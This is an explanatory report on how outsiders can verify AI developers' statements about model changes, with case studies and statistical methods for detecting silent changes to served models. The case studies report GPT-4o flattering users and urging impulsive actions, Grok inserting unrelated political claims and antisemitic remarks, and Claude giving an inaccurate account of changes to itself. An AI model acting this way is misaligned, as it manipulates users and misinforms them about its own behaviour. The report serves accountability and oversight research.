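# How AI developers can make their official statements about model changes verifiable

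## What AI developers say about model changes, and what checking it involves

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing them after release. They announce some of these changes in blog posts, release notes, technical documents and notices about faults. People outside the company rely on these statements because most of them can only use the model over the internet and see the text it returns. They usually cannot check whether a statement is genuine, whether anyone has reworded it since publication, whether other readers got the same version, or whether it describes the model now answering requests. Most of the methods that could help come from software security, where engineers have long needed to know exactly which program a warning or an audit refers to.

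### What can change behind a model's name

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers. Users request it by name, and the name leads to an endpoint, a network address at which the provider serves the model. A model change is any change to what the provider serves under that name. The change can be in any of the parts that together produce an answer: the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, the routing or the numerical precision. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's text. Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them. Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Numerical precision is the number of bits the provider uses for each weight; using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to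 run and can change its answers.

Changes to the system prompt, routing or numerical precision can matter as well as new weights. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added an instruction about brevity to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. Routing changes can be accidental. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), Leshin, Shah and colleagues switched a model on their own server from 16-bit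 to 8-bit numbers, and their monitoring program detected a change in its answers at the next reading.

Filters can change a test score more than many retrainings do. The testing company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that differ only in how Vals treated the questions the filters blocked: 93.18% when Vals let an older model answer them, and 55.56% when it counted them as failures.

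Providers change their models for ordinary reasons. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure, and adds that providers often give no notice. A provider may also serve different configurations to different people at once, for instance while it introduces an update region by region. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats such routine maintenance, rather than deceit, as the baseline problem. Maintenance alone can mean that a test result no longer describes the system being served.

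### Fixed versions and movable names

Some model names always refer to the same version, while others can be pointed at a new version whenever the provider chooses. OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" for a version that a customer can lock in so that behavior stays consistent. That definition appears on the page for *chat-latest*, even though this name refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. The only snapshot listed on the page is chat-latest itself. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name at a new version on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

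A model's name alone doesn't show whether it refers to one fixed version or can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is a movable name for the most recent dated version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which follows the same pattern, refers to one fixed version. Google distinguishes four kinds of name for its Gemini models. Its "latest" names move with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and its documentation says only that "stable" models usually don't change.

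A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID will not change, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers (its filters) and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's candidates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how both models processed images, kept the names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun the evaluations they had done before the fix.

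Ristea and Mavroudis write *r(i; c)* for the configuration that a name *i* leads to in a context *c*, which includes the time, the user and the region. A name is stable over a set of contexts if *r(i; c)* is the same configuration in all of them. A safety claim that relies on the name holds only across the contexts in which the name is stable. Over two months, they collected 69,600 readings, across six model names, of a label that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the configuration behind them. None of the names, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to support a safety claim. OpenAI sets the label itself, and a new value doesn't necessarily mean that users would notice a difference. Still, the results show that a date in a name is weak evidence that everything behind the name stayed the same.

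### The statements and who relies on them

Official statements, meaning those issued in a developer's name, come in several forms. A launch announcement presents a new model. Release notes and changelogs record smaller updates in a line or a paragraph. A model card or system card describes a model, its tests, its limits and its safeguards, and can run to hundreds of pages. A safety framework states what the developer commits to do about dangerous capabilities. An incident notice reports a fault, often on a status page. For example, Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes about two hours of problems caused by a configuration mismatch.

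Businesses that build software on a model read changelogs to learn whether their product will still work. Outside evaluators need the model card and release notes to know what they are testing. Regulators depend on the same documents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to document their models, and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires them to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Both requirements assume that a model's name keeps referring to the same system. Journalists quote the documents as evidence. Fortune (2026), for example, used the Claude Fable 5 system card to report a safeguard that weakened some answers and was "not visible to the user".

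Even finding everything a developer has disclosed about a model is difficult. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section titles. It concludes that this inconsistency keeps auditors and users from reliably following changes between versions. Two statements about the same model can also differ in what they cover. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch post for Claude Fable 5 left out the hidden safeguard that its system card described. A published text may also apply to only part of the service. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for current models. Some chats with web search turned off use that version, but other chats use versions that Anthropic does not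 publish.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers must take a model card at face value, because its claims come without proof and nothing stops the publisher from lying in it.

### Four questions about one release note

A reader who wants to check an official statement may be asking any of four things:

1. Did the developer issue it?
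2. Is it unaltered, and since when?
3. Does everyone see the same complete record?
4. Is it true of the model that the developer serves now?

An invented company, Larkspur, might post this about its model, Lark 2, on March 3: "Today we adjusted Lark 2's safety filter so that it refuses fewer harmless medical questions. The weights and the system prompt stay as they were."

Larkspur did write the note. But on March 20, an employee deletes the words "and the system prompt" after learning that somebody had changed the prompt as well. A visitor on March 21 sees a genuine Larkspur page whose text differs from what Larkspur published on March 3.

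Larkspur could instead leave the wording of its March 3 note unchanged but write privately to its business customers on March 5, warning them that the new filter also blocks some chemistry questions. Someone with a perfect copy of the March 3 note could not tell from it that the second notice exists.

Now suppose both notices are public and intact. On March 10 an engineer switches Lark 2 to 8-bit numbers to save money, and nobody documents the change. Every reader still sees the same complete set of Larkspur's statements, but those statements no longer describe Lark 2 accurately. Even without that change, the note could have been false on the day it appeared. A statement's accuracy also doesn't show that Larkspur made it, since someone else could describe Lark 2 accurately in an anonymous post.

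### How an evaluator can be misled

Four threats correspond to these questions: an impostor, a later silent edit to a statement, a statement that the developer withdraws or shows only to some readers, and an unannounced model change. For example, an evaluator who tested Lark 2 in February and found that it refused nearly all requests for help with dangerous chemistry may want to know in March whether that result still holds.

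An impostor could publish a notice that Larkspur has replaced the weights, and the evaluator would discard a valid result. A forged assurance that nothing has changed would keep an outdated result in use. Impostors sometimes gain access to official channels. For example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) reports that someone used OpenAI's press account on X to advertise a crypto token. Where developers offer models for download, impostors can also fake the model itself. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite uploads to Hugging Face under names that imitate well-known organizations, and an evaluator who picked one of those would be testing someone else's model.

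A silent edit to a model's description can make an evaluator's records misleading. The evaluator uses the description of Lark 2 that Larkspur posted in February to identify the system behind the February result. If someone has reworded that description since, the evaluator attributes the result to a system that may never have existed. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the wording of two entries from 2025 differs slightly between a copy from June 2026 and one from August, and neither copy marks an edit. These changes look like grammar corrections and are surely harmless, but a reader with only the August copy could not have told a grammar correction from a change of substance.

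Selective notice is harder to detect because nothing looks wrong to the evaluator. An evaluator who is not a business customer would miss the chemistry warning and keep reporting February's refusals as if the old filter were still in place. Two evaluators who received different notices might accuse each other of sloppy testing. If Larkspur withdraws a notice, an evaluator who relied on it can no longer show that it existed.

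When a developer doesn't announce a change, there is no statement to check. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a problem before answering, but the reduction appears in its release notes in an entry dated February 4. Going by those dates, an evaluator who tested the model in December and checked the notes in mid-January would have found no sign that the results were out of date. Ristea and Mavroudis trace the error of relying on outdated results to a claim that contains two assertions. "Lark 2 refuses dangerous requests" means that somebody tested a certain configuration and it refused, and that people who use the name Lark 2 now reach that configuration. A test in February supports the first assertion but doesn't show which configuration people reach in March.

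### Hashes, key pairs, signatures and commitments

Nearly every proposal for checking statements uses a few basic ideas from cryptography, including the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins `d7a8fbb307d78094`. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a completely different-looking hash, which begins `e4c4d8f3bf76b692`. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who had kept the hash of Larkspur's note from March 3 could detect the deletion of March 20 by computing the hash again. The old hash has to come from somewhere the editor does not control, because if it is on the same web page as the note, the person who alters the note can also replace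 the hash.

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not identify an author. To let readers check that a statement is its own, a developer creates a key pair, which is two linked numbers, and publishes one while keeping the other secret. The developer then uses the secret key and the exact text, usually through the text's hash, to compute a piece of data called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If a word is changed, the check fails, and producing a valid signature for the new wording requires the secret key. Readers still need to know that the public key belongs to the developer, and anyone who steals the secret key can produce signatures that pass the check.

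A commitment is a published hash that lets an author fix a text now and reveal it later. Suppose Larkspur has found a security flaw and does not want to describe it until the repair is finished. It can publish the hash of its incident report on March 3 and the report itself on April 3. Readers then hash the report themselves. If the result matches the published hash, Larkspur had settled on that wording by March 3 and has not changed it since. Larkspur should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the text. Otherwise, if the report is short, an outsider could work out what it says early by hashing likely texts until one matches.

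Larkspur could still publish nothing, or sign one notice for business customers and a different one for everyone else. To find out whether their notices differ, readers need to compare what they received. A transparency log is meant to make this possible. It is a public record where entries can be added, but not altered or removed without detection. Checking the model itself is a separate problem. Someone who downloads a model's weights can hash the files and compare the result with a hash the developer has signed, but a user of a hosted model receives only answers and has no files to hash.

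## Cases of hijacked accounts and model changes users could not see

### Statements the developer never made

On September 23, 2024, scammers took over OpenAI Newsroom, the X account of the company's press office. They announced a cryptocurrency called $OPENAI and promised its holders access to future test programs. The post linked to token-openai.com, an imitation of OpenAI's website with a button for connecting a crypto wallet, most likely so that the scammers could empty it, according to heise online's *Again*. The account had more than 54,000 followers. It also had a gold checkmark, X's badge for verified organizations, as Morse (2024) notes in *OpenAI's X account pushed a fake token as crypto scams soar*.

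The posts stayed up for about an hour. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it knew of the breach and was looking into it, but Futurism found no follow-up on the Newsroom account, where followers had read the fake announcement. Futurism counts five takeovers of OpenAI-linked accounts in about two years, four of which promoted the same token. Earlier victims included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, in June 2023, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in 2024.

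A careful reader could see that the link did not lead to openai.com. The checkmark did not help, because it identified the account and not the person using it. The failure concerned the first of the four questions, whether the developer issued the statement. If the intruders had claimed that OpenAI had replaced a model's weights, they would not have needed a link, and readers would have lost the best clue that the post was fake.

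Hackers also took over Anthropic's account on X and promoted a fake CLAUDE token, according to an undated BeInCrypto report. They had reportedly bought 10% of the supply beforehand and quickly sold it at a profit. Anthropic removed the post but had issued no official statement about the breach at the time of the report.

In April 2026, a false statement about an incident spread without its author having to hijack an account. After part of Claude Code's source code leaked, an X user wrote on April 2 that Anthropic had "just confirmed" that the leak was an April Fools' stunt, that the code was fake, and that the company had made up a model called Mythos and its test scores. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) found that the leak was real. An Anthropic spokesperson had acknowledged the error, and efforts to remove the code from GitHub, a code-sharing site, would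 have made little sense for a prank. Mythos was also real, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners that June. A reader who found no such confirmation on Anthropic's website could still have assumed that the company had given it elsewhere.

Most impersonation of AI developers probably has more ordinary aims. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, October 2026) describes 1,258 samples, analyzed by the security company ANY.RUN, that involved fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides that steal passwords and browser sessions. These attacks imitate products and do not forge statements about models. Among the 2026 cases covered here, only the April hoax invented a developer's statement about a model or an incident.

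Genuine notices can reach the public as strangers' posts about what Anthropic supposedly wrote, the same unreliable form the April hoax took. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes a warning to Claude users whose own computers were infected with malware that steals logins. Anthropic emailed the affected users, and the incident became public when some of them posted the emails on social media, according to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026).

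### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

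OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, judging by a thread of the same name (2025) on its forum. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. It believed these ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, and that it had launched anyway because the other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

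OpenAI admitted in the same post that it had not proactively announced the update, because it "expected this to be a fairly subtle update", and that its release notes had contained too little information. Whether OpenAI told users about the change therefore depended on its forecast of the effects, and none of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. A rule requiring notice only of important changes would have had the same weakness, since OpenAI thought this one was minor.

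Users could see that GPT-4o had become more flattering, but not whether new weights or a new system prompt was responsible. Within a week OpenAI had changed both. The statements were genuine, and there is no sign that anyone altered them. But until April 29 the public record failed on the third and fourth questions because it was incomplete and did not describe the model in service, so users could not tell from it what they were talking to.

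OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to list their known limitations. Outsiders can check this promise only when a change becomes known in some other way or when OpenAI later discloses its date. OpenAI was late to add an entry for its January 2026 reduction in GPT-5.2 Thinking's working time, which suggests that it did not follow the practice consistently.

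### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to users on X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. xAI explained on X on May 15 that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 the previous morning, getting around the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the post and points out that xAI did not say who had done it or exactly what they had changed. An xAI co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Engadget's *Grok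 kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls.

Outsiders could read Grok's strange replies but not its prompt. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps a public history of each file's revisions, and invited comments on every change. This gave outsiders more to check than any other remedy the developers offered in these cases.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the prompt that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 12, an explanation appeared under @grok, the account through which the chatbot answers users. The post attributed the remarks to several lines in the prompt, including an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The independent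 AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) checked xAI's published prompt history on GitHub and found that this line had never appeared in that history. xAI updated the GitHub files by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it was deployed.

The published prompts let an outsider show that xAI's record was incomplete, but they were not enough to establish whether the prompt was the real cause. In *13 posts tagged "xai"*, Willison made a reasonable guess from the published text two days before the explanation appeared, but he picked different lines from the ones in the explanation. A reader, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt edit could push a well-trained model so far. Testing that would require the full prompt and the exact version of the model, both of which xAI controlled.

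The files worked well when xAI kept them current. After fixing two other problems with Grok 4 on July 15, the company published the new prompt lines, and Willison could see what it had added and that it later extended one instruction by three words. Informal statements left no such record. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI employee, had written on X that the company did not protect its system prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. That post is now gone, and Willison's readers know its wording from a screenshot someone else took.

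Few developers publish even this much. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only Anthropic and xAI, out of eight developers, published the system prompts of their leading systems. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that does so for its chat products. Anthropic presents its prompts on one long page, so Willison had to split the page into files and give them artificial dates to compare versions.

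### Faults in how Anthropic served Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker responses more often than it should have. Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

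Anthropic's dated notices are still on its status page. In *Model output quality* (2025), the September 9 entry says the first bug lasted from August 5 to September 4 and a second from August 26 to September 5. On September 12 Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, and on September 17 it linked to a full technical report. The notices are a good record of how the company's understanding developed, but they began about a month after the first bug did, so any evaluator who tested Claude Sonnet 4 in August may have measured the fault without knowing.

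The notice was also vague. Anthropic wrote that the first bug, a routing error, had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may well be true of the whole month, but it omits the 16% peak that the later technical report disclosed. Outsiders could compare the two statements but had no way to check either against Anthropic's traffic.

When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a reply from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who explained that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote. The bugs of 2025 show that this argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider can keep every weight unchanged and still serve worse answers, though they do not show that Clinton was wrong in 2024. The 2025 failure concerned the fourth question, which Anthropic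 itself could not have answered correctly for weeks.

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026 in Claude Code and two related products. Besides the brevity instruction of April 16, Anthropic identified two earlier changes. On March 4 it lowered the default level of reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. On March 26 it tried to save users money by deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic restored the higher effort on April 7 and fixed the bug on April 10.

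Anthropic's explanations were scattered. It announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box inside the program, and the head of Claude Code wrote about it on X on March 6. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, the company pointed to that X post. According to the dates in its later report, Anthropic had reversed the setting nine days before the article was published, and the memory bug, which Axios did not mention, had already appeared and been fixed. Anthropic published the full account on its engineering blog around April 23.

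Users could see and change the effort setting, but nothing on the screen revealed the bug. Anthropic's own use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. In mid-April, an outsider who had read every public statement would have had a true explanation of one cause and no explanation of another. The case therefore fails both the third and fourth questions, although nobody forged or rewrote anything.

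A chatbot's reply about changes to itself can't replace a developer's account. The reply may sound official, but it is generated text, and the chatbot often has no access to the facts. When an analyst asked Claude about the decline, Claude said in an answer quoted by Axios that Anthropic had reduced default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai". According to Anthropic's report, the changes affected only Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

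### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and this time it described the relevant intervention the same day, in a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage. Requests about cybersecurity or biology that triggered a filter would go openly to an older model. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or computing infrastructure to train them, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user.

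Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal state to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to alter the model's behavior. Each method is a model change that would apply to one request and not to the next under the same model name.

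Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect would have been close to zero for most customers, but could have been much larger for those organizations. If they sent an average number of requests each and accounted for all the affected traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening at least 30% of the answers they received. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be at least 3%.

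Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared that Claude would speed up rival developers who were building equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing them would avoid helping those most willing to break them. Anthropic explained why it hid the restriction in a statement from ClaudeDevs, an X account it had recently created to explain product decisions, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn how to get around it, so making one robust would have taken time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, and Anthropic could ship sooner.

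Critics attacked both parts of the policy. Goldman (2026) collected their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic was entitled to restrict this use but had made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

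I find the second objection harder to answer than the first.

A researcher who gets a quietly weakened answer instead of an open refusal may not know to use another tool, and may build on the answer or conclude that an idea does not work.

The passage in the system card was genuine, public and, as far as anyone knows, accurate, but users could not tell when the safeguard it described was active. A poor answer about chip design might have come from the safeguard or from the model's ordinary limits. Evaluators had the same problem. Vals AI could calculate its two scores for Fable 5 only because it could see which questions the filters had blocked. With a hidden intervention, a tester would have had one score and no way to tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. Readers who trusted Anthropic could answer the fourth question for the service as a whole, but not for any particular reply.

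By the afternoon of June 10, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Under the new design, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps go to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user gets a notice. Software developers who reach the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to have flagged requests switched automatically to another model. The spokesperson warned that the change might cause the filters to flag more harmless requests. Users still have to trust Anthropic when they see no notice, because its absence does not prove that nothing else acted on their request.

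On June 11 Anthropic also changed its *System Card* (2026), replacing the description of the safeguard and listing the affected passages in a changelog at the front. This is much better than a silent edit, but the changelog only summarizes the old wording, so readers who want the original sentences have to rely on people who copied them. Readers can check a later correction more strictly because an archived copy exists. The June 11 text called the overall alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" further on (Anthropic, 2026). The June 25 changelog lists a correction of the summary to "very low", and the two copies differ in just that way.

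### The cases against the four questions

| Case | Did the developer issue it? | Is it unaltered? | Does everyone see the same complete record? | Is it true of the model served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Newsroom takeover, September 2024 | **No** | Scam posts deleted after about an hour | No correction on the account | Not about a model |
| Invented Anthropic "confirmation", April 2026 | **No** | Not relevant | Readers could not rule out a statement elsewhere | **No**; the leak and the model were real |
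| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | No known edits | **No**; no proactive announcement and thin release notes | **No**, until the withdrawal |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Yes | No known edits | **No**; prompt unpublished | Outsiders could not check |
| Grok prompt, July 2025 | Presumably; posted as @grok | No known edits to the prompt files | **No**; blamed lines missing | **No**; published prompts did not match |
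| Claude bugs, August–September 2025 | Yes | Dated updates kept | **No**, for about a month | **No**, for weeks |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Yes | No known edits | **No**; partial accounts in several places | **No**; one cause undisclosed until late April |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Edited, with a changelog | Public, but missing from the launch post | Users could not tell for a given answer |

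In the six cases of model changes, nobody forged the developer's statement. A signature on each one would have confirmed that the developer wrote it, which readers already had good reason to believe, but would not have revealed the missing prompt lines or the routing error. In the two impersonation cases, readers needed to know who was speaking, which they could not have learned from any test of a model.

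These cases cannot show how often such events happen, because companies that explain nothing are missing from them. Three of the six model changes come from Anthropic, which may reflect its willingness to publish detailed reports as much as the number of its faults. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it published a long account only of the one that went badly wrong.

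The sample also favors changes that made answers noticeably worse, because user complaints helped reveal most of them. Complaints are also unreliable. People may notice a model's flaws more as they get used to it, a possibility Axios raised about Claude in April 2026, while Anthropic was dealing with real faults. A change that makes a model slightly more persuasive, or weakens its refusals on a subject few people ask about, might cause no complaints. Finding such changes requires regular tests of the served model, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

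## Outside tests of whether a served model has changed

A tester can send a served model the same prompts every week and compare the answers, but the answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the provider's software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the most probable token. Answers can still vary at that setting because servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch slightly affects the arithmetic, as does the type of chip. The tester therefore has to ask whether one unchanged model could have produced both sets of answers.

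### Telling a change from chance

Suppose an evaluator asked Lark 2, an invented model from Larkspur, to name a color 100 times in February and 100 times in March. It answered "blue" 62 times in February and 51 times in March. To judge the gap of 11, the evaluator splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, notes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If the model has not changed, the month attached to each answer is an arbitrary label, so the real gap should look like the gaps from the random splits. About 15% of random splits give a gap of at least 11, so chance is a reasonable explanation. With 1,000 answers a month and the same percentages, fewer than one random split in a million would give so large a gap.

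Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there was none, and its power is the probability that it detects a change that did happen. The tester sets the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, by deciding how unlikely a difference between the two sets of answers must be by chance alone before it counts as a change. Power is harder to control because it depends on the size and kind of change as well as the number of answers. A test that nearly always detects a new model may almost never detect a small edit to the system prompt, so a result of "no change" means little until someone establishes which changes the test could have detected.

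A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for a single test, but a monitor that checked 189 endpoints every hour would raise about 227 false alarms a day. Continuous monitors therefore need stricter rules. The Stability Monitor that Leshin and colleagues built sends 800 short requests for each reading and accumulates evidence over successive readings before it reports a change. This delays detection. When they lowered the temperature of their own test model from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor took 18 readings to detect the change.

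The tester must also decide what to compare the new answers with. Earlier answers from the same endpoint show whether the service has changed, while answers from a trusted copy of the model show whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. A new system prompt can change the service without replacing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models without replacing them, and found that two established text tests wrongly reported a substitute model 67% and 53% of the time. Those are false alarms for someone who suspects a swapped model, but they are correct for someone who wants to know whether Lark 2 still behaves as it did in February, because a new system prompt is then a model change. Wang and colleagues' own test uses the model's choice among equivalent tools, such as two calendar programs, and reduces the false alarms to 7%. Because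 it is less sensitive to system prompts, it would be a poor way to detect edits to them.

### Comparing samples of text

The test that produced the 67% figure is the usual starting point for this research. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave a model 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and had it continue each one for up to 50 tokens, about ten times per fragment. They did the same with a reference copy. To measure how alike two continuations of the same fragment are, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the two samples is

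*D* = (average *k* within the reference sample) + (average *k* within the new sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples).

If the same model wrote both samples, two texts from different samples are about as alike as two from the same sample, and *D* is close to zero. If the model has changed, texts from the same sample are more alike than texts from different samples, so *D* rises. Shuffling the answers between the samples, as in the color example, shows how large *D* can get by chance.

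At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model ran at lower numerical precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the reference copies, including all of Perplexity's. Some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimization that could alter answers. The results are too old to judge the individual companies by, but they showed that an outsider could find such differences for less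 than a dollar per audit.

Frequent monitoring costs far more. Testing one endpoint this way every hour would cost about $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, or roughly $28,000 for 189 endpoints.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the annual cost per endpoint to 14 cents. They used an option that some providers offer: along with each token, the service returns the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. The method has four steps:

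1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request and average the values for each candidate token. If a candidate is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Do the same at another time, take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average those differences.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two periods to see how large a difference chance would produce.

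Testing with log probabilities takes fewer queries because each reply contains more information. Suppose Lark 2 gave one token a probability of 60% in February and 55% in March. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,500 answers from each month to detect that shift four times out of five. The log probabilities show it almost directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by batches and chips.

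A single letter is enough because retraining a model, or storing its weights at lower precision, usually shifts its probabilities on every subject. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights in response to one example. When they deleted weights at random or by size, the method reliably detected the loss of about one in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed half of them to be deleted. All the methods they compared had trouble detecting LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

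The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the next day's and reported a change only if the average difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test and probably missed many small changes, because an average difference of 1.0 means that a typical candidate's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

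It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of these are duplicates, because the same change showed up on the free and paid versions of a model. One, at the provider Chutes, was probably superficial, since the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

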